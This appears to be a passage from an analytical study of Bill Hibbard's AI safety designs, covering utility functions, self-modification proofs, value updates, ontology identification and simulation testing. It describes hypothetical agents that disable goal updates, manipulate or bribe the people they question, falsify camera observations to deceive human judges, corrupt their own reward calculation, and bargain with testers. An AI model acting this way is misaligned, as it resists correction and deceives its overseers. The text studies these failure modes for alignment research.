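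He had made an early version of the argument to Muehlhauser in April, in reply to the worry that an AI might kill people to reuse the atoms in their bodies. He wrote that an AI with an accurate model of human values would gather atoms only as long as doing so increased its utility. This is also why he objected to calling resource-seeking a "drive" or an "instrumental goal". In his framework, an agent has one utility function and no separate urges that could compete with it. It takes a harmful step only because the step increases its utility, and the step would no longer do so if utility fell when people suffered.

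The argument works well for an agent choosing between outcomes that are certain. Hibbard's agent has a reason not to kill everyone, because doing so would lower its score almost to zero. An agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, an example Hibbard took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has no such reason.

Real choices involve risk, however, and the agent maximises an average over possible outcomes. Suppose that everyone rates a safe future 0.7 and a more prosperous one 0.8, but pursuing the second carries some risk of extinction, which everyone rates 0. With a plain average of people's ratings, the agent pursues the more prosperous future whenever the risk is below 12.5 per cent. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), the limit is about 9.7 per cent. An agent could therefore cause extinction while correctly maximising its utility function, even though everyone gives extinction the lowest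 possible rating.

Most people would probably refuse such a gamble, but the ratings do not record this. If Anna would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for the extra prosperity, and she rates the prosperous future 0.8, she should rate the safe one at least 0.792. Hibbard's procedure does not lead her to choose her numbers that way, because the agent asks her to rate one future at a time and never to compare risks. Hibbard admitted that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function, but he did not connect this to the claim about extinction.

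Hibbard himself said that the extension to abhorrent actions protects people only from what a large majority would abhor. In April he had told Muehlhauser that the most difficult issue was hatred between groups, and that filtering out people's wishes to destroy or subjugate others might require "semantic surgery" on the values given to the AI. The finished design has no such filter and relies instead on f and on most people not wanting atrocities. Hibbard later conceded that trusting everyone's collective judgement carries risks, citing slavery in the United States and the Nazis' rise to power in a democracy.

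He also admitted that he could not prove the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour, and that a simulated person only visualises a future rather than living in it. He thought that people as a group would still recognise a catastrophe. That is plausible for an obvious catastrophe, but less so for a harm that is hard to see, such as loneliness or a gradual loss of freedom.

### Errors in the simulations

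Hibbard's claims about the acting agent assume that it predicts the world and people's judgements accurately. He defended this assumption by comparing the agent to long-married couples who can finish each other's sentences. But spouses learn about each other from ordinary life, whereas the agent would have to predict people's reactions to futures unlike anything in its history. It would also search those futures for the highest rating, which makes it likely to find ones that its simulated judges overrate. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about recognisers of smiles.

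Averaging over many people would remove only some of the errors. Hibbard expected it to filter out individual inconsistencies, which it would do if the errors were independent. If each rating has a typical random error of 0.2, the average of 10,000 ratings has a typical error of only 0.002. But one program simulates everyone, so it may make the same mistake about all of them. If it overestimates by 0.2 how much each person would enjoy living without work, the average is also 0.2 too high, however many people it includes.

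The surrogates are a bigger gap, because Hibbard stipulated that they are safe and have human-level intelligence without explaining how to make them so. A machine that can hold long conversations with a person needs some goal of its own, and if its designers cannot write down human values, they face the chicken-and-egg problem again on a smaller scale. In his book, Hibbard also argues that isolation makes the surrogates less dangerous, because a surrogate that knows only one person cannot build a model of society and use it to gain power. But an isolated surrogate could still manipulate the person it knows, and if the surrogates share a design, they could all push people in the same direction without communicating.

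The repair would not correct that influence, because it protects people's values only after the acting agent starts work. If each surrogate gradually persuaded its companion during training that machines should make all important decisions, the learning agent would record the new opinion accurately, and the acting agent would treat it as what people value now.

The surrogates might be too limited to provide the right evidence, even if they were perfectly safe. The history would show how people respond to conversation partners of roughly their own intelligence, but the acting agent would be far more capable and could do things to people that no surrogate had tried. Its model would be least reliable at predicting the effects of its most powerful actions.

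## Can the goal follow people as they change?

An agent that serves the values people hold today has no reason to change those values, but a generation later it will be serving values that few people still hold. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard asked whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He expected people's values to change as they became richer, more intelligent and better educated, and he thought they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving their old values.

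Letting the goal follow people's values is one remedy, but the agent could then raise its score by changing those values instead of improving the world. Hibbard's 2012 design avoided this by having everyone judge the future as they were when the agent started work. By January 2015 he had published a design in which the people judging can change, with a rule meant to stop the agent from changing them for its own benefit.

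### Why an agent would keep its goal

Hibbard had already proved that, under certain conditions, an agent free to rewrite itself will not change its utility function. The proof is Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, and he repeated it in his book.

An ordinary agent chooses an action at each step. The agent in the proof also chooses the policy it will follow from then on, a policy being a rule that gives a choice for every possible history. After history h, the policy π chooses an action a and a next policy π′. The value of following π is

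v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

These are the equations for an ordinary agent with the policy added. The best policy, π*, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. An agent that changes its utility function also changes its policy, because it will then choose actions that suit the new goal.

The proof starts by assuming the opposite of what it sets out to show:

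1. Suppose that after some history, the agent would gain by switching from π* to a different policy. The new policy, combined with some action, must then have a higher value than π* combined with the same action.
2. Each of these values is an average over the observations that could follow the action. If the new policy has the higher average, it must do better than π* after at least one of those observations.
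3. At that point both policies have the same history, so they have the same utility so far. The new policy's advantage must come from what it chooses next.
4. But π* chooses the best action and next policy after every history, so no policy can choose better ones. The assumption was therefore false.

The agent scores every possible future with its current utility function. By that standard, a successor with a different goal could not do better than a successor with the same goal.

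The proof depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. An agent might instead halve the value of anything that isn't immediate, however long the delay. If it can have 0.6 at step 5 or 1 at step 6, it values them at 0.3 and 0.5 at the start, so it prefers to wait. At step 5, it prefers the immediate 0.6 to the delayed 1, which it still values at 0.5. At the start, the agent would therefore gain by rewriting itself so that it will wait. With a constant γ, its preference between the two never reverses, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

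Hibbard also assumed that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. If a bank could read the program and lent money only to agents whose programs always repaid, an agent might gain by rewriting its own program to always repay. Finally, he assumed that the agent changes its policy only if the new one scores strictly higher, since otherwise it could switch to any policy that scored equally well. In his book, Hibbard added that the agent must have enough computing power to evaluate the equations.

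The proof does not cover improvements to the agent's predictions. An agent can't use its present model to find out that another model would predict better, because it would be relying on the model in question to make the comparison. It has to test both models against past observations. Hibbard therefore made relearning the model a built-in part of the agent rather than an action it chooses.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about his self-rewriting Gödel machine. According to Hibbard's summary, such an agent would not change its utility function in any way incompatible with the current one. Schmidhuber's machine needs a formal proof for each change, whereas Hibbard's agent calculates the values directly.

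Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) strengthened Hibbard's result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Hibbard had shown that at least one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, but his proof allowed for equally good policies that change themselves. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent evaluates the future correctly and follows any best policy, it will rewrite its code only into code that serves the original goal just as well. It may do so to run faster, for example. Designers therefore do not need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty could prevent useful improvements.

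The agent has to predict how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour, and it has to judge the results by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug allows it to enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose that its average reward is 0.6 while it tries to win and would be 0.1 if it stopped trying:

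| How the agent evaluates the command | Score without the command | Score with the command |
|---|---|---|
| It expects to stop trying, and uses its current goal | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| It uses the goal it would have afterwards | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| It uses its current goal, but expects to go on trying | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the first agent has a reason not to enter the command. The second has a reason to enter it, and the third is indifferent and might enter it by chance. Hibbard's equations describe an agent of the first kind, because the agent predicts the results of the new policy and scores them with the present u.

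### An update the agent would resist

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard suggested that the acting agent redefine its goal periodically, perhaps at every step. It would relearn its model, ask the simulated people for their current values, and update its list of people. The people already on the list would decide by consensus who else counted as human, so the list could grow to include those born later or created by new technology.

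Hibbard recognised that the proofs about self-modification do not apply to updating the goal as people change. The proofs concern changes that an agent makes because its current utility function favours them, whereas the agent's program would carry out these updates regardless.

The reasoning behind the proofs also gives the agent a motive to prevent the updates. Suppose people today rate a city built for cars at 0.8 and a city without cars at 0.5, and the agent predicts that in 20 years they will rate the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.9. If the update happens, the agent will then remove the cars, and by today's ratings each later year will be worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. The agent can avoid that loss by disabling the update now. Better predictions make the problem worse, because an agent that did not foresee the change would have no reason to prevent the update.

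In his book, Hibbard described this problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. It arises whenever designers build in a step that does not serve the agent's goal. For example, an agent that has to maximise something within a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 interview by MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, he called such steps "special" actions.

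Hibbard considered the same problem when deciding how the agent should count the dead. Designers could have the program remove people from the list once they had actually died. He thought this would not lead the agent to cause deaths, but would be another built-in step that conflicted with what the agent was trying to maximise. He preferred to keep the dead on the list with a rating of 0.

### Cake or death

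Armstrong called this danger motivated value selection in a paper for a January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Designers can't avoid it by starting with an agent that has no values, because such an agent would have no reason to do anything, including learn.

Armstrong gives the example of an agent that considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, so it values each cake and each death at 0.5. It can make one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes the three deaths. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking the cake or causing the deaths. Judged by its current values, asking is worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. That is less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it doesn't ask.

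The agent mistakenly uses its present values to judge what it will do after learning better ones. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. An agent with Hibbard's periodic updates would make the same comparison and resist the updates for the same reason.

An agent that judges each outcome by the values it would have in that outcome can still go wrong. Suppose it is undecided between cake and death, but already knows that its programmers will say "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake at full credit and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths at half credit, scoring 1.5, so it has an incentive not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would try very hard to get the answer "cake". Armstrong suggests that an agent in this position could put its questions to carefully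 chosen people, ask when they were tired, or use leading questions and bribes.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign, on average, to any set of values being correct. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must also hold given any particular fact. For example, suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that the right choice is whichever is harder. Overall, cake and death remain equally likely to be right, but the agent would still rather not hear the answer, because it would then have to produce one of the harder thing instead of three of the easier.

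This condition works for an agent that is learning the answer to a question, but it is harder to apply when the agent's actions will help form people's values. For example, if the agent's transport policy will determine whether people come to love or dislike cars, choosing a policy changes the values it can expect them to hold. The agent could meet the condition by treating people's values as already settled, but then the goal would no longer follow people as they change.

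Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent. When its designers change its goal, it pursues the new one, and it neither gains nor loses anything from the change itself. Such an agent would have no reason to block Hibbard's updates. Hibbard instead chose to have the agent learn to predict values that already take the updates into account.

### An agent that predicts its own scores

Hibbard introduced the self-modelling agent in 2014, partly to solve a computing problem. His earlier agents chose actions by calculating ahead through possible futures. A real agent can only approximate this calculation, so it should be able to judge whether a faster computer would help. But it can't use its present computer to work out everything it would calculate on a faster one in time to act.

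In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard has the agent learn from its record instead. At time t, it does the following:

1. For each past action, it adds up the utilities from that action to the present, with the usual discount, and scales up the total as if the record continued for ever.
2. It adds these past values to its history, as if they were extra observations.
3. It finds the program that best explains the expanded history. This program has to predict the values as well as the world.
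4. It uses the program to predict the value of each action it could take next, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

The past value of the action at step i is

Σ γ^(j−i) u(hⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where the sum is over every step j from i to t, and hⱼ is the history up to step j. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the utilities since the action have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The discounted total is 0.5 + 0.54 + 0.729 = 1.769. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, gives about 6.5, the value of a steady utility of about 0.65 for ever.

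The agent does not calculate beyond its next action, because the values it predicts already include the later consequences of similar actions. If past increases in computing power were followed by higher utilities, the model can learn the connection. Hibbard compared this to Ferreira's finding of an approximate relation between how far ahead a chess program searches and how well it plays. Someone who knows that relation can estimate the strength of an improved program before building it.

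In the MIRI interview, Hibbard also compared the agent to DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. That program learned to use the picture on the screen to predict the score it could expect after each action. DeepMind's program is a practical system, whereas the self-modelling agent is a mathematical definition that designers could only approximate.

The version in Hibbard's book can also choose an action at random. In a guessing game such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, an opponent with more computing power may learn to predict the agent's every move. Choosing heads or tails at random wins half the games. The agent records its random choices and learns what they are worth, so it can choose at random when it expects to gain from doing so.

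The same method removes the conflict over updates. If the agent recalculates its utility function as people change, and uses each new version in its record of past values, the model learns to predict the results of the whole updating procedure. The agent chooses actions using these predictions, so the updates are part of what it tries to maximise. By contrast, the agent in the city example compared every future by today's ratings, so it had a reason to stop the ratings from changing.

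This depends on the record being long enough. In the earlier example of a drug, the first step shows only the pleasure, which scores 1, compared with 0.6 for a steadier life. With γ at 0.9, the values calculated from the scaled record after that step are 10 for the drug and 6 for the steady life. After all eleven steps, they are about 3.2 and 6. The agent recalculates the values as more evidence arrives, but until then it may prefer new actions whose harmful effects have not yet appeared.

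The condition that Everitt and colleagues later identified also points to a risk. The self-modelling agent chooses the action after which it expects its own calculation to produce the highest number. If an action would damage the calculation so that it always gave the maximum, an agent with an accurate enough self-model might predict that maximum and favour the action. Hibbard did not allow the agent actions that directly change its program. But he recognised that it could change the program indirectly, for example by building another machine to do it, and that no simple filter could exclude every such action. He relied mainly on the agent having no motive to change its program.

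### Which people should judge?

The self-modelling agent still needs a utility function based on human values. Hibbard wrote it with three arguments:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h)

The agent learns its model from the history hₘ. It uses that model to simulate people as they are at the end of the history hₓ, and the simulated people judge the history h. In the 2012 design, hₘ and hₓ are both the history up to the moment the agent starts work.

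Hibbard considered two ways of choosing judges for the new agent. In one, each past action could be judged by the people who existed just before it. The record would then include the judgements of successive generations, and the model would learn how values change. But Hibbard thought this would also give the agent an incentive to alter people so that they gave higher ratings.

Alternatively, the agent could use the same judges to rate all its past actions and update the judges from time to time. Each calculation would use one set of judges for every action, so the model could not learn that changing people raises the ratings. But the agent would choose its actions as if the judges stayed the same, while its program kept replacing them, so the agent would again have a reason to stop the updates.

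Hibbard chose the first method and added a rule against altering the judges. His formula already gives some protection, because an action's results are judged by people as they were before it. If the agent drugs everyone at step 50, the people of step 49 judge the result. The drugged people judge only later actions, so their higher ratings do not add to the value of drugging them. The incentive to drug people is therefore weaker than Hibbard suggested for an agent that considers only the value of its next action. It would be stronger for an agent that also planned to raise the values of its later actions.

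But the earlier judges may not notice what has happened, because they still see only a short interval at the end of each history. They could also accept a series of small changes, each making the next judges more willing to accept another.

### Comparing the judges before and after

Hibbard's rule measures how far an action's value rises when later people judge it. The agent calculates the value of the action by the standards of the people just before it. It then judges the same record of events, with the same model, by the standards of people at each later step. The difference is

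δ(n) = value as judged at step n − value as judged just before the action

Since the events and the model are the same in both calculations, only the judges differ. Suppose that an agent gives everyone a talking electronic companion, with these results:

| Who judges the record | Value of the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People just before the action | 6.00 | |
| People just after it | 5.70 | −0.30 |
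| People one step later | 6.10 | 0.10 |
| People two steps later | 6.15 | 0.15 |

People dislike the companions at first and then come to like them. Hibbard offered three possible conditions for deciding whether an action has improperly changed its judges, and left designers to choose one:

- Condition 1: no difference is above 0.
- Condition 2: the differences do not add up to more than 0.
- Condition 3: the total is not above 0 after multiplying the first difference by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on.

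If the action meets the chosen condition, its recorded value is 6.00, the value given by the people before it. If not, its recorded value is 0, and the model learns to predict a low value for similar actions.

Condition 1 fails here because two of the differences are above 0. Condition 2 passes because they add up to −0.05. Condition 3 fails because −0.30 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.35. The result also depends on when the agent checks. If the differences do not change as the record grows, the results are:

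| Differences so far | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | passes | passes (−0.30) | passes (−0.30) |
| −0.30, 0.10 | fails | passes (−0.20) | passes (−0.10) |
| −0.30, 0.10, 0.15 | fails | passes (−0.05) | fails (0.35) |

Hibbard described Condition 3 as a test of whether a straight line fitted to the differences slopes upwards, but his formula fits a line through the origin, which can give a different answer from an ordinary fitted line. If the differences are −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10, an ordinary line slopes upwards, but Hibbard's total is −1.0, so the action passes. If all three are 0.10, an ordinary line is flat, but his total is 0.60, so the action fails. The formula is more sensible than the description because the difference is 0 by definition for the people just before the action, so a line showing how later judges depart from them should start there.

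The rule could catch some changes that the earlier judges miss. Suppose the earlier judges see only cheerful people and value the action at 9, while the drugged people value it at 10. The difference is 1, and the action gets 0. The rule also covers creating new people who are easy to please, because they would be among the later judges.

But the rule assumes that the action caused the difference. People's standards also change for other reasons, such as a war, a fashion or another of the agent's actions. Suppose the companions make people easier to please, raising the value by 0.1, while an unrelated change makes people more demanding and lowers it by 0.2. The difference is −0.1, so the companions pass every condition. If people are becoming easier to please for reasons unrelated to the agent, even harmless actions could fail. If every action failed, the agent would have no basis for choosing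 between them.

The rule also gives the value 0 only to past actions, and the agent must learn from them to recognise similar ones in future. It may therefore have to alter some people's values before it learns not to. Its initial learning period does not help, because Hibbard gave every action from that period the value 0, whether or not it changed anyone's values. He proposed a later training stage in which designers would make the agent experience self-improvement and damage so that it learned their effects, but they could hardly corrupt people's values for the same purpose.

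### Would the rule forbid education?

People who receive a good education may come to value it more than they did before. Suppose an agent builds schools, and people value the results at 6.0 beforehand and at 6.5 afterwards, once they have learned to enjoy books and science. The difference is 0.5 at every later step, so the schools fail all three conditions and their recorded value is 0. The schools would have passed if they had made people harder to satisfy.

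Medical treatment could fail for the same reason. Suppose Anna, before treatment for her depression, rates her recovery at 0.9, and would rate the same future at 0.95 once she was well. If treating her counts as an action under the new rule, the treatment gets 0, even though she wanted it and was glad of it afterwards. The 2012 design included her consent through her present rating, whereas the new rule depends only on whether later ratings are higher.

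Condition 2 is more lenient towards changes that people dislike at first, as pupils may dislike school. But it may only delay the failure, because any lasting increase will eventually outweigh a temporary fall. In the companions example, the differences add up to −0.05 after three steps. One more difference of 0.15 would bring the total to 0.10, and the action would fail.

Hibbard expected advanced AI to reduce poverty and improve people's education, health and intelligence. He thought these improvements could bring people closer to agreement about the common good, which would make the agent's goal a better protection against harmful actions. But his conditions would penalise some of the changes he hoped for. To separate education from manipulation, a rule would have to consider how people changed their minds, such as whether they had heard good reasons and could have rejected them, but the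 differences in ratings do not contain this information.

### Confidence in place of proof

Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would never corrupt human values, because whether it does depends on how well its model generalises from past actions to new ones. He thought it might be possible to estimate the probability instead. He cited Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter's argument that statistical learning is far more efficient than exact logical reasoning, and concluded that designers may have to rely on statistical confidence for safety as well.

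The 2012 proof does not apply to the self-modelling agent. In his book, Hibbard listed four ways the agent departs from the proof's assumptions. It can only approximate the best action, it predicts values instead of calculating ahead, the environment can modify it directly, and it sometimes acts at random. He showed that an ideal agent with a utility function based on the same judges and conditions would not rewrite itself. But this result covers only an agent that has unlimited computing power and interacts with the world only through its actions and observations.

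Hibbard proposed practical safeguards for the real agent. Designers could keep it in the learning stage until the estimated errors in its model and utility function were small enough. The program could include checks on any new hardware it used, and designers could devote substantial resources to defending it against attack. He also told MIRI that systems based on logical deduction would offer a better chance of proving safety, but that he knew of no compelling demonstration of one.

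In the book, Hibbard listed eight parts that his design needs, including model-based utility, the three-argument function, the self-model and the conditions on changing people. He wrote that a proposal this complex was likely to contain errors, and that the prospects of proving it ethical were very low.

Statistical confidence is also difficult to establish for an agent that chooses its own actions. Suppose designers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find that the model correctly predicts whether each one corrupts people's values. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong about fewer than 3 in 1,000 actions chosen the same way. But the agent picks the actions with the highest predicted values, and these may include the ones its model misjudges, as with the smile recognisers. Its error rate could therefore be much higher than in the test.

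## How can a goal refer to people in a model not yet learned?

In all of Hibbard's later designs, a designer writes down what the machine should care about, and the machine then has to find it in a model that it builds afterwards. For the goal "John Smith is healthy", the machine has to pick out one man from everything in its model, and then whatever in the model amounts to his health. In Hibbard's notation, a procedure called proc does this work:

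u(hₘ, h) = proc(λ(hₘ))(h)

λ(hₘ) is the model the agent learns from its history hₘ. The procedure turns that model into a rule for scoring any history h.

For the physical world, which designers know only in part, Hibbard treated the description as an assumption about the environment that the agent needs to function. He expected designers to be able to make valid assumptions and write descriptions flexible enough to match structures in the learned model, but he gave no general method for matching them.

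In Hibbard's first imaginary world, the goal refers to the variable that the agent does not observe, and exactly one variable fits that description. Hibbard noted that the description would fail if no variable fitted it, or if several did. It would therefore fail in his second world, which has two hidden variables.

### A fact without a variable

A description can also be true of the world and yet match nothing in an accurate model. In Hibbard's second world, a visible variable S takes a new random value every four steps, and the hidden variables R and V keep count. R changes at every step, and V changes after each step at which R is true. But to predict S, an agent only needs some way of counting to four. It could use two other variables, A and B, where A becomes the opposite of B's last value and B copies A's last value:

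| Step | R | V | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | true |

Both pairs predict S equally well. The rules for A and B are shorter, and Hibbard's agent prefers shorter programs, so it would learn A and B.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to guess R, and correctly describes R as the hidden variable that changes at every step. Neither A nor B changes at every step, so the procedure finds nothing. The agent's model still contains all the information, because R is true exactly when A and B differ, but it has no single variable for R.

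A better procedure could also search combinations of variables. There are 16 ways to compute a true-or-false value from A and B, and two of them change at every step. One is R and the other is its opposite, so the designer would have to add a detail that distinguishes them, such as that R is false just before S changes. Hibbard claimed only that the agent's model would be accurate about S, which was enough for the goal he gave it. In a model of a city, John Smith's health would probably be a far more complicated combination, and the designers could not check the candidates one by one.

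### When the model's categories change

A successful match may not last, because the agent keeps relearning its model. De Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper for the Singularity Institute. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent changes to a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms at all.

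Hibbard wrote in his book that the laws of physics are not settled and that advanced machines might never stop searching for the right mathematical form for their models. He offered this as a reason to doubt proofs of safety. It also means a machine may have to identify John Smith again in each new kind of model.

De Blanc considered defining the goal by observations alone, as AIXI does, since an agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. Like Hibbard, he rejected this because the agent may manipulate its reward signal. He proposed instead that programmers write a utility function for an old model they understand, which is then translated to the new model. A map links each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one and gives each link a probability. The new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

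To find the map, de Blanc also used a second map from the old model to the new one. A program adjusted both maps until the two models matched as closely as possible in the results they predicted for every action and in their sensor readings.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and then discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program produced this map:

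| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so the translated goal assigns 1 to place 5 and 0 to the other places.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If the goal had been to stand in the old place 2, the same map would give 1 to the new place 2 and about 0.5 to place 3. Whether 0.5 is right for place 3 depends on why the programmers wanted the agent in place 2, and neither model contains that information. A person's health is more like a place in the middle of the corridor than an end, because sensors give only inconclusive evidence of it.

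De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only on models with a finite number of states, and large models require too much computation. Even for the corridor, the program settled on different maps from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) gives an example in which a goal's terms match nothing in the machine's new model. Programmers want a machine to make diamond, which they measure by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model. The machine then develops a nuclear model of physics, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome in the new model scores the same. The machine's choices would then depend on the tiny remaining probability that the old physics was right.

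Hibbard's agent uses only the single most probable model. If nothing in that model matched the description and the procedure then returned 0, every action would have the same value.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, named the general problem ontology identification. They asked how to find the terms of a goal in a given world model, and which kinds of model make this possible. The LessWrong forum article *Ontology identification* removes several other difficulties by considering a diamond-making agent with unlimited computing power and no rivals. Diamond is also much easier to define than human welfare, but the article still anticipates problems in writing a utility function that identifies the diamond.

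The agent can apply Hibbard's procedure afresh to each new model, which is an advantage over the programmers' tool in the diamond example. Given a description of Smith's appearance, voice and address, the agent might find him whether the model represents his body as atoms or as something else. Soares similarly suggested that a machine could reinterpret its labelled examples whenever its model improved. He thought this promising but far from a precise method. He suspected that it would require a better understanding of models with several levels of detail, since people do not usually think of the things around them as atoms.

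An agent that matches the description again to each new model can still match it to the wrong variable. Suppose the old model has one variable for Smith's general well-being, and the new model has separate variables for his physical condition and his mood. If the word "healthy" fits physical condition better, the agent will stop counting his mood. The goal has then changed, even though the model has improved and nobody has altered the description, and the agent has no reason to report the change.

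### Asking people instead of looking for them

The two-stage design avoids much of this difficulty. Its designers list the people who count, and the acting agent questions simulated versions of those people through the same channel that the surrogates used. The agent therefore does not need a description of Anna or a definition of health.

Soares later described a similar arrangement, in which designers label part of the machine's model "the model of the operator" and write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. In Hibbard's proposal, the rule is to ask the modeled people what they prefer.

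Asking should also be more reliable than a description when the model changes. Any new model has to account for Anna's recorded conversations, so the agent can still question her through it, whatever its internal structure.

The agent still has to know that a reply answers the question and comes from Anna, not from someone who has picked up her device. For a young child, it has to question the right parent. In the later design, in which the judges change over time, it also has to know whether a simulated person has died, because it then records a rating of 0. It can't infer death from silence alone, since a sleeping person doesn't answer either. Hibbard also suggested that people could refuse a surrogate and still have their values counted. These people would have no channel of their own, so the agent would have to find them in the model after all.

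These tasks are much easier than recognising happiness, and designers could test many of them on real people. The harder task is left to simulated judges such as Anna, who has to look at a display of a possible future and decide whether the people in it are well. This was the recogniser's job in the 2006 dispute, but an accurate simulation of Anna would not mistake molecular smileys for people.

But a more convincing imitation might deceive her. Soares gave the example of animatronic figures that claim to be happy, which trainers might never think to label worthless. Anna would reject these figures if she knew what they were, but she might not be able to tell when she sees them on a display.

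Hibbard's agent would have a motive to deceive the listed people who judge possible futures for it. Hibbard built the display they see from simulated observations, which are what the agent's cameras and microphones would record in that future. Suppose the judges would rate an ordinary good future 0.7. In another future, people are neglected, and the judges would rate it 0.1 if they saw this. But the agent has arranged for its cameras to show a prosperous city, so the judges rate that future 0.9 and the agent will choose it over the good one.

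Defining the goal over the agent's model was meant to remove the motive for falsifying observations. This works if the agent scores the state of the modelled world directly. Here the agent scores people's opinions of what its sensors would show, so it again has a motive to falsify observations. This is true even if the agent's model has no errors and represents the neglect accurately.

If designers built the display from the model's internal states instead of its simulated cameras, someone would have to identify which states represent people, walls or pain. The interviews were meant to avoid this matching problem. Hibbard mentioned the possibility of extracting values from the model without going through its interface, but wrote that "we do not know how to do that."

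### What is true and what a person would believe

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, described a closely related problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the machine, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the cameras will show after any series of actions. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still showed it in place. A person who compared plans by watching the forecast videos might approve one of them. The predictor may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it had to model the theft to forecast the video.

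The designers want to train another program, the reporter, to answer questions using the information inside the predictor. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that translates directly from the predictor would answer all of these correctly, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when a person would be wrong, and the training examples do not include such cases.

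Preferring the simpler reporter may not help. A reader commenting on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an AI Alignment Forum post, pointed out that a strong demand for simplicity might rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a large and sophisticated predictor. A program that imitates a person's beliefs need not become more complicated as the predictor grows. The post itself raises another problem. If finding the right concept requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear how a machine could get that understanding from a narrow set of answers to factual questions. "Healthy" may be such a concept, since people can agree on every fact about a heavily sedated man and still disagree about whether he is well.

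Hibbard's two-stage agent is designed to predict what a person would believe. This suits its goal, which is a future that people would approve of after exploring it on a display. If its designers wanted people to actually be well, they would need the direct translator, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

### Inspecting the future before acting

Hibbard had proposed a way for designers to catch mistakes in a goal before a machine acts on it. Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), described a system that would test a proposed agent in a simulation and show people the results. It works as follows:

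1. The learning agent from the two-stage design learns a model of the world.
2. The system uses this model to create a simulated world with simulated people in it.
3. The proposed agent acts in that world, pursuing its goal until a set end time.
4. The system repeats the simulation many times, because the model includes chance.
5. When all the runs have finished, the designers explore them on a display.

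The display would combine features of Google Earth and Vis5D, a program Hibbard had helped create for exploring weather simulations. Designers could zoom in on any place, move forwards and backwards in time, and compare several runs side by side. The system would mark the people it recognised with icons whose colours and shapes showed their condition, and calculate statistics about wealth, health and intelligence.

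The simulations would show the future that the agent's goal leads it to seek, according to the model it has learned. Hibbard did not expect them to predict the future accurately, but they would still expose many bad goals. Designers could simulate a happiness machine becoming powerful and see Yudkowsky's mannequins before building the machine, provided that the model could represent such technology.

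Hibbard took precautions to keep the tested agent from influencing its testers. The agent might learn from its model that it was in a simulation, and offer to serve the testers in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. The testers therefore see nothing until every run has ended, when it is too late to help the agent. In the 2012 version, the agent's utility is also 0 at every step after the end time, so it gains nothing from later events.

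This cutoff distorts the last part of each run, because an agent with no future will not begin long projects, including harmful ones. Hibbard recommended setting the end time later than the period the designers want to study. A more patient agent needs more extra time. If γ is 0.9, steps more than 44 away contribute less than 1 per cent of the value of a steady utility. If γ is 0.99, that threshold is 459 steps. Hibbard wanted γ close to 1 in his own designs, so they would need long simulations.

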